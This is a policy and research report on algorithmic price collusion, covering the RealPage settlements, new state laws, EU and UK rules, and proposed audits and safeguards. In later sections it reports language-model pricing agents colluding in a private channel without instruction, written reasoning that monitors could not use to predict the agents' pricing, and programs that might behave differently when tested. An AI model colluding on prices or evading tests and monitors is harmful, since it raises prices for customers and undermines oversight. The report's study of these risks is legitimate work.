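The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if the software allegedly pools competitors' confidential data, and fail otherwise. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, instead see a potential conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits that the Supreme Court might resolve. The first reading fits the opinions better because the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with one another, while the Third Circuit had to decide whether they plausibly had.

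The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their claims. If Cendyn's records show that its recommendations to each hotel used only that hotel's own data and public prices, the guests' case will be much weaker.

### RealPage and apartment rents

The US government has used a similar theory against RealPage, the country's largest supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings. It sued the company in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the US Department of Justice alleges that RealPage used landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and expected occupancy, both to train its models and to recommend rents to competing landlords.

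It also alleges that the software contained "guardrails" that pushed rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage meetings. In a hypothetical example, the software lets a rent rise by up to 5% after a good week but fall by at most 2% after a bad one. A $2,000 rent that rose and then fell by the full limit would end at $2,058, compared with $1,995 if both limits were 5%.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The main terms are:

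- When recommending a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models that use such data may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future ones may not distinguish between areas within the country.
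- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must be the same in both directions.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions of pricing strategy.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

If a building has less than two years of data, one exception allows the use of data from a comparable building with a different owner, but only one in another metropolitan area.

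RealPage paid no financial penalty in its antitrust settlement with the US Department of Justice (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). The settlement received final approval in May 2026, according to the headline of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

The settlement's terms restrict information exchange more than coordination through public prices. They should make it much harder for RealPage to act as Bob, but its software can still read competitors' advertised rents and respond to them. Landlords who use the same model may also keep getting similar advice, because the model learned how tenants react to prices from the same historical data.

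Several landlords have settled too. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a judge approved a deal with Greystar in March 2026, and *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a final judgment concerning LivCor. In July, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge. It argues there that landlords who licensed software they understood would probably align their prices were agreeing to align them. This argument is close to the one that failed in Las Vegas, but the government also alleges that confidential data was shared.

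No court has yet ruled on the evidence against RealPage in these federal proceedings. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but private settlements bar them from seeking compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District of Columbia's own case was set for a jury trial in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

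### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) covers every industry and has applied since January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more firms or people that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices or other commercial terms. The data can be public, so the definition would cover much ordinary repricing software.

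The prohibitions are much narrower than the definition. A firm breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. The law therefore probably prohibits little that was previously legal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025). In *AB 325* (2025), its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee likewise says that the bill "clarifies" existing law.

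A less conspicuous clause, which changes what a complaint under California's antitrust law must include, may matter more. Plaintiffs must still show that an agreement is plausible, but they no longer have to include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". This helps them because such evidence is often in the vendor's code and records, which they usually can't see before their case proceeds.

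New York's law covers only housing but goes further. According to the New York State Senate's page for *Senate Bill S7882* (2025), nobody may knowingly or recklessly help landlords agree not to compete, including by running or licensing software that performs a "coordinating function". One part of that function is collecting past or current prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the definition makes no exception for old data. According to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025), landlords may still use software that relies only on their own data.

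Multifamily Dive (2026) describes New York's law as the first state ban of its kind. RealPage sued before the law took effect on 15 December 2025, arguing that it restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge considered the company only "marginally" likely to win on its First Amendment argument. The state has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed that request in late October, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

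If RealPage wins, states may struggle to ban price recommendations as such. They could still ban agreements to follow them, since antitrust law has long prohibited competitors from agreeing on prices.

Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2025. The bill would require courts to presume an agreement when competitors share confidential data through a pricing algorithm. A vendor like the one in the Atlantic City complaint would then have to disprove the agreement. Programs that only read public prices would not trigger the presumption. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

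### What EU law adds

Article 101 can apply even when firms never reply to each other. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. Agencies could still offer larger discounts by taking extra technical steps. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that an agency that knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. The message was essential because it let each agency know what the others had been told.

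The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors) treat an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm as an indirect exchange between the competitors. Under the guidelines, a firm is also liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm chose the price. Neither rule makes it illegal for two separate programs to respond to each other's public prices.

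Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position, does not require an agreement. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant firms illegally exclude competitors and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* page. In the new text, the European Commission (2026) explains that several independent firms can hold a dominant position together. This *collective dominance* can arise from tacit coordination alone, under four conditions:

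1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, for example by following a leader.
2. Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. Each expects to lose from departing from it. The Commission does not have to prove that anybody threatened or carried out a punishment, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough.
4. Other competitors and customers cannot undo the coordination.

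The Commission says algorithms can help firms watch each other in markets that would otherwise be less transparent. Algorithms from platforms or other third parties may also help firms coordinate even if they differ in size or costs. The Commission therefore thinks algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance", although it admits it has rarely used this part of the law.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers would probably meet the last three conditions. They see each other's prices, undercutting usually costs them money, and no new seller can enter in the main experiment. It is less clear whether two tables of numbers can have a common understanding, though a court might infer one from their stable behaviour. Sellers that charge high prices by mistake would fail the third condition, because undercutting would be profitable.

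Even then, dominance alone is not illegal, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse. The new guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which keep competitors out, and two sellers that both charge 6 exclude nobody. The Commission could instead argue that their prices are excessive, which is a separate kind of abuse. It says its test for dominance applies there too, but it would still have to determine what price is too high. The guidelines clarify how tacit coordination could fall under Article 102, but they do not make high prices illegal in themselves.

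### Britain can act without finding an agreement

UK law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. The CMA warned in March 2026 that a firm may break the law if it could reasonably expect a recommended price to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody told it that the price did. Software suppliers can be liable too. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's annual turnover. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report an exchange of sensitive data through a shared algorithm.

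It discusses two further situations that are harder to prosecute. In one, firms use programs that predictably follow a leader and punish price cuts. In the other, advanced AI systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. If the conduct doesn't amount to an agreement or concerted practice, the CMA cannot fine the firms for it under the ban on anticompetitive agreements.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to open a market investigation and order changes without deciding whether firms had an understanding. This could work well for tacit collusion between programs, because nobody has to prove what a program or its owner intended. The CMA would still have to show that some feature of the market harms competition, and find a remedy that works.

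### Should tacit collusion count as an agreement?

In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, Fisher (2026), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, argues that US courts should be more willing to find tacit agreements. These are illegal in principle, but plaintiffs need more and more evidence to prove them. Fisher revives the judge Richard Posner's argument that a seller who raises its price is implicitly making its rivals an offer, which they accept by matching it. If all of them gain from the high price and keep to it, the result is much like a contract.

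The main argument for this view is that if two sellers charge 6, their customers lose just as much whether the managers met or their programs learned to punish price cuts. Requiring an agreement also made more sense when rivals usually had to talk to coordinate reliably. If software makes talking unnecessary, more of the harm will fall outside the law.

The best-known objection comes from Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. A court can order managers to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices. Judges also aren't equipped to set reasonable prices, because they would have to estimate each firm's costs and demand.

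An order to ignore rivals' prices might not lower prices, since some sellers in Baek and colleagues' study reached the joint-profit price without looking at their rivals. It would also stop a shop from matching a competitor's discount, a common way for shops to compete.

Fisher suggests that courts could ban the shared use of algorithms that keep prices above the competitive level. This remedy is practical when competitors use the same vendor, although a court would still have to decide which prices are too high. It does not help when each firm has developed its own program. Fisher also says that empirical evidence demonstrates that pricing algorithms facilitate coordination, but the few studies of real markets cannot support a claim that strong.

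Turner's objection is, however, weaker for software than for people. A court cannot make a manager forget that a price cut would start a price war, but it could order a firm to remove from its software any rule that punishes price cuts, and have someone check that it did. The law could then target the strategy instead of the price. This approach requires tests that can tell punishment from an ordinary competitive response, because a firm that cuts its price after being undercut could be doing either.

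### Conduct that remains lawful

Harrington's two booksellers would probably still not be liable under the US and EU bans on agreements, since they acted independently and their programs saw only public prices. The California law wouldn't change this, because they neither conspired nor coerced anybody. If both had bought the same program, *Gibson* suggests they would still not be liable, as long as they had not agreed to use it and the vendor did not share their confidential data.

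Price leadership and high prices that result from faulty learning are lawful for the same reason. Exploiting a rival's pricing rule is also lawful in most cases, because only one firm is trying to raise prices, though laws on dominant firms may apply if that firm is powerful enough. The FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" even when firms have no agreement. If the FTC wins, it could use the same law against other firms that exploit predictable rivals, though a court might limit its ruling to companies of Amazon's size.

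Anthropic's language-model agents agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, as human cartels do, although no person had told them to. If a firm's agent did this in a real market, the firm could hardly defend itself in the EU by blaming the software. In the US, the plaintiffs would have to show a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and a court would have to decide whether messages between two programs can commit firms whose managers never read them. If the agents instead reached the same prices by watching each other's public offers, the court would have no messages to consider.

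## Proposed tests and safeguards, and how they have performed

Two programs can keep prices high by watching each other, without exchanging messages, but their prices and sales can still be audited. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only one seller's records. The auditor estimates the seller's swap regret, which is what it would have gained by replacing every use of one price with another while its rivals' prices stayed the same. If the regret is close to zero, the seller has been responding to its market as profitably as it could, and the proposal treats it as competitive.

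### How an auditor would calculate regret

Suppose seller 1 in the two-seller market can charge 4, 5 or 6. Both sellers charged 6 in 80% of rounds and 4 in the rest, perhaps during a price war. The table shows what seller 1 would have earned at each price.

| Rounds | Share of rounds | Profit at 4 | Profit at 5 | Profit at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charged 6 | 80% | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Both charged 4 | 20% | 32 | 30 | 24 |

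When seller 1 charged 6, it could have earned 4 more by charging 4 or 5. When it charged 4, it could not have done better. Its swap regret is therefore 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per round, or 9% of its average profit of 35.2. The result is the same whether seller 1 feared a price war or had never noticed that 5 was more profitable, so the audit covers mistakes as well as collusion.

In practice, an auditor sees only what the seller sold at the price it charged. The seller's program must therefore choose its prices partly at random and record the probabilities. Suppose it charges a price of 5 in a random 5% of rounds and sells 8 units each time. The auditor counts each of those rounds as 8/0.05 = 160 units and every other round as zero. The average across all rounds is 8, a fair estimate of what the seller would sell per round at a price of 5. The auditor uses such estimates to calculate the seller's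 regret, adds a margin of error, and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target level.

A simpler test, which compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, is too lenient. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It offers them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the seller passes the test, even though it would have gained by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

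### What a pass guarantees

If every seller's swap regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no seller could gain by replacing one of its prices with another, even knowing what its rivals tend to charge when it charges that price. In the two-seller market, the only correlated equilibrium is both sellers charging 4.

Sellers can pass the audit even if their prices never settle. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players cycle through six combinations of moves forever without any swap regret. The audit therefore guards against collusion but not instability.

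The guarantee also fails if only one seller passes the audit. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market with identical goods, a seller without swap regret still ended up with high prices because its rival set high prices at random. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) reply that the rival would fail the audit. That is correct, but a regulator would then have to audit every seller, including any whose managers set prices by hand and have no probabilities to report.

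Regret can also be low when prices have risen considerably. If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 4.5, each could gain only 0.28 by undercutting, less than 1% of its profit, yet they earn 44% of the extra profit available from collusion. A seller's profit barely changes with small price changes near its best price, so the auditor needs a very strict threshold.

### How much data the audit needs

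A strict threshold requires a lot of data. Suppose a seller sells at most one unit per round. Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable after

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, r the target regret, π the lowest probability of charging any price, and α the accepted risk of error.

With ten prices, a highest price of 1, a target regret of 0.05, a 1% minimum probability for each price and a 5% risk of error, the audit needs data on about 6.8 billion successive prices (T). Collecting that much data would take more than 200 years at one price per second, or about ten weeks for a seller that draws a new price for each of 100 million daily visits. The pass rule includes the margin of error, so a competitive seller with too little data fails. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the data requirement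 is large and think the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales.

Their 2025 version no longer requires a seller to try every price. If the seller never charged a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as it did at the next lower price it tried, or that every customer would have bought if it tried no lower price. A seller that always charges 6 will therefore normally fail. This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient and still reliably catch sellers with high regret.

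### Sellers that appear to have higher costs

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost per unit, so it assumes whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look most competitive. In the example with the price war, production is free and regret is 3.2. If the auditor thinks the cost could be anything from 0 to 3, it will assume a cost of 2, and regret falls to 0.4. If seller 1 had charged 6 in every round, a cost of 2 would have fully explained its behaviour.

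Sellers can benefit from this without lying. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail at the true cost and pass at the assumed one. (This comparison leaves out the margin of error. With it, a million rounds, the length of these runs, would be far too few for either seller to pass.)

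Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, and that third-party software could log the costs sellers enter. This is workable, but it again requires estimating each firm's costs, a task Turner thought judges were badly equipped for.

### Can competing programs avoid sharing information?

Sellers that all pass the audit may still set prices that move together. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that learn well cannot always avoid this. They argue that regulators should not ban all exchange of information between the programs.

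They illustrate the proof with a learner that has three actions in a market with two possible conditions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Condition B | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 500 rounds of condition A are followed by 500 rounds of condition B. A learner without swap regret plays action 1 throughout condition A and earns 250. It can then keep playing action 1 for at most 250 rounds, because after that it would have earned more by playing action 3 every time it played action 1. It cannot switch to action 3, because action 2 pays more in condition B. It must therefore play action 2 for at least 250 rounds, and it finishes with at least 250, whereas no single action would have earned more than 0.

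The learner beats every fixed action because its choices follow the changing condition. The full proof replaces that condition with a rival program that learns gradually, so the learner's actions come to carry useful information about what the rival is doing. Banning all such information would therefore also ban programs that compete well.

This is a good argument against a total ban, but most of the measures that Hartline and colleagues criticise are narrower. California's law prohibits shared algorithms only as part of a conspiracy or coercion, and Klobuchar's bill presumes an agreement only when competitors share confidential data. Two programs can learn from public prices without meeting either condition. Hartline and colleagues concede that their example is a worst case, and they support closer scrutiny of vendors that combine competitors' sensitive data.

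### Warnings, damages and an extra competitor

Language-model agents can follow written instructions, so the simplest safeguard would be to tell them not to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared such a warning, which told the agents that someone was monitoring the market, with two other measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market. The second measure deducted expected damages from an agent's profit, and the damages grew the longer the agent's price stayed above the competitive level. The agents saw the lower profit but not the formula. The third measure added a competitor that picked random prices around 1.47.

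Garra tested each measure seven times with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and seven times with their volume prompt, which includes a statement that lower prices increase sales.

| Measure | Competitive price | Price with profit prompt | Price with volume prompt | Profit-prompt runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
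| Expected damages | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random competitor | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The damages worked well while taking only about 5% of profit from agents with the profit prompt late in the runs. The idea comes from an earlier model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but fixed fines do not. But the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price. A real one would have to estimate it, and would punish honest sellers whenever its estimate was too low.

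The random competitor had the largest effect, partly because it was a real seller that took customers from the other two. A regulator cannot easily create such a firm. The agents also charged less than the competitive price, which suggests that they misjudged the new market rather than learned to compete in it.

Garra reports that the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under any of the measures. With seven runs each, this is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared, and prices still differed by 0.13 under the warning.

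### Certifying agents before they set prices

Warnings can also backfire. In *Position* (2026), researchers at Mila, IBM Research and Tara Research tested a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies competed in the same market for 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

| Instruction or measure | Average price | Profit gain |
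|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with behaviour and thoughts monitored | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with fines set by another copy of the model | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Maximise profit, with internal steering towards competition | 1.49 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion made them charge more and earn less, which left both customers and sellers worse off. Because profits fell, the instruction would have looked successful if judged by profit gain alone. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so part of the problem may be that the small model handles extra text poorly.

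Only steering the model's internal activity brought prices close to the competitive level. To develop this method, the researchers replayed earlier runs from each round to see how expected profits changed. They picked the 50 largest changes towards collusion and the 50 largest towards competition. They then used the model's reasoning at those points to find a pattern in its internal activity that separates the two groups. Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model was reasoning raised or lowered its prices.

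The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength of the steering. But when another copy of the model read the agents' reasoning, it put the probability of collusion at 32–34% every time. None of the seven models used as judges could track the change in behaviour. The researchers conclude that regulators cannot rely on an agent's written reasoning, and should require firms to show through behavioural tests that the agent competes. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them.

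The experiment shows that reading the model's reasoning is a poor way to predict prices. It is weaker evidence that collusion went undetected, because the researchers count any profit above the competitive level as collusion and don't report whether the agents punish price cuts. The steering may simply bias the model toward higher prices, in which case its reasoning would contain no plan to collude.

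### Does a test predict behaviour among real rivals?

An agent that passes a test may behave differently when it competes with other firms' agents. In the experiments in *Position*, steering also worked with three sellers, but had less effect when only some of them were steered. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs earned lower profits against unfamiliar rivals, while Lee's DeepSeek sellers earned higher profits against Gemini rivals.

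Goldstein makes the same point about trading programs. They learn from an environment made up largely of other programs, so studying each one alone is not enough. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten models can fill a market of four sellers in 715 ways, even if every firm uses the same prompt.

A program might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. This risk is one reason they prefer to audit data from the real market.

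A certificate could still be used more narrowly, to show before deployment whether an agent punishes price cuts. A tester could make a simulated rival undercut the agent and calculate whether the rival profited from doing so, as researchers have done with Q-learning sellers. This would not take the billions of rounds an audit needs, but it would not show what prices the agent will reach with untested rivals.

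### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can change sellers' incentives without inspecting their software, because it decides which offers customers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) study this using theory and simulated Q-learning sellers in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. The platforms they model give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices.

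The simplest such rule is to show only the cheapest offer, or both if the prices are equal. In the two-seller market, a seller that is the only one on display sells 18 − 1.5p units. If both charge 6, each earns 36, and one that charges slightly less earns almost 54, compared with about 36 without the rule. But the rule also makes a price war hurt sellers more, because competing to be the cheapest drives the price down to zero. Under the threat of a permanent price war, sellers will stay at 6 if their discount factor is at least 1 − 36/54, or 0.33, compared with 0.53 without the rule, so the rule makes collusion easier for patient sellers to sustain.

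The platform can reduce this problem by letting a seller that cuts its price keep the better position for a while, even if its rival matches the cut. If the protection lasts ten rounds, the sellers need a discount factor of about 0.90 to stay at 6. Sellers that reprice daily have discount factors well above that, so the protection would have to last much longer. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, the full benefit could also require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules might be hard to defend to the sellers who lose their place.

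The platform must also want lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xingchen Xu, Stephanie Lee and Yong Tan simulated Q-learning sellers on a platform that recommends products. Recommendations that maximised sellers' total profit strengthened collusion, while those that maximised sales led to lower prices. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale has some interest in maximising both.

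### Supervising trading programs

Financial regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, on the theory that people struggle to coordinate without them. Goldstein argues that this approach may need to change because his simulated traders coordinated without either, but he does not say what should replace it.

One candidate is a regret audit, which would detect regret in both the quiet and the noisy versions of Dou, Goldstein and Ji's first market, whatever its cause, because a speculator could have earned more in a single round by placing a larger order. The audit fits their simulated bubbles less well because, as Hartline explains, the standard theory assumes that each action affects profit only in the current round, whereas inflating a bubble is profitable only over several rounds. Goldstein thinks regulators may need to worry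 even more about this kind of manipulation, because it makes prices unstable as well as wrong.

Other safeguards are aimed directly at instability, and the economist Markus Brunnermeier has made proposals on two of them, stress tests and randomization. In a stress test, a supervisor could run many firms' trading programs together in a simulated market, apply a shock such as a sudden wave of sales, and see whether the programs make it worse. This would address Goldstein's objection to testing programs alone. But the reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulated market resembled a real one.

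Randomization could mean delaying each order by a short random time, so that programs with the same data don't all sell at once. This gives buyers time to arrive but does not reduce the number of shares for sale. If buyers stay away, the price still falls, but more slowly.

Authorities can also influence programs through what they publish. In Yang's simulations, public information made currency attacks rarer but less predictable. A central bank might accept that trade-off if it can survive an occasional attack, but not if a single attack would exhaust its reserves.

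### When one safeguard undermines another

Some measures against instability can affect collusion, and some measures against collusion can affect stability. Random delays make it harder for traders to tell whether a rival has stopped colluding. In Dou and colleagues' market, moderate noise weakened collusion, but heavy noise restored the extra profits through error. Noise can also set off accidental price wars, as in Green and Porter's model.

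Rewarding price cuts can make prices less stable, as the resetting cycles on Amazon illustrate. If a platform strengthens the reward, average prices might fall, or the cycles might only get faster.

Publishing prices involves a similar conflict. Germany's petrol database informs rival stations as well as drivers. If regulators delayed the data for everyone, stations would be slower to retaliate against a price cut, but drivers would also be slower to find it. Regulators could instead give drivers current prices and rivals delayed ones, but a station's software can easily pose as a driver.
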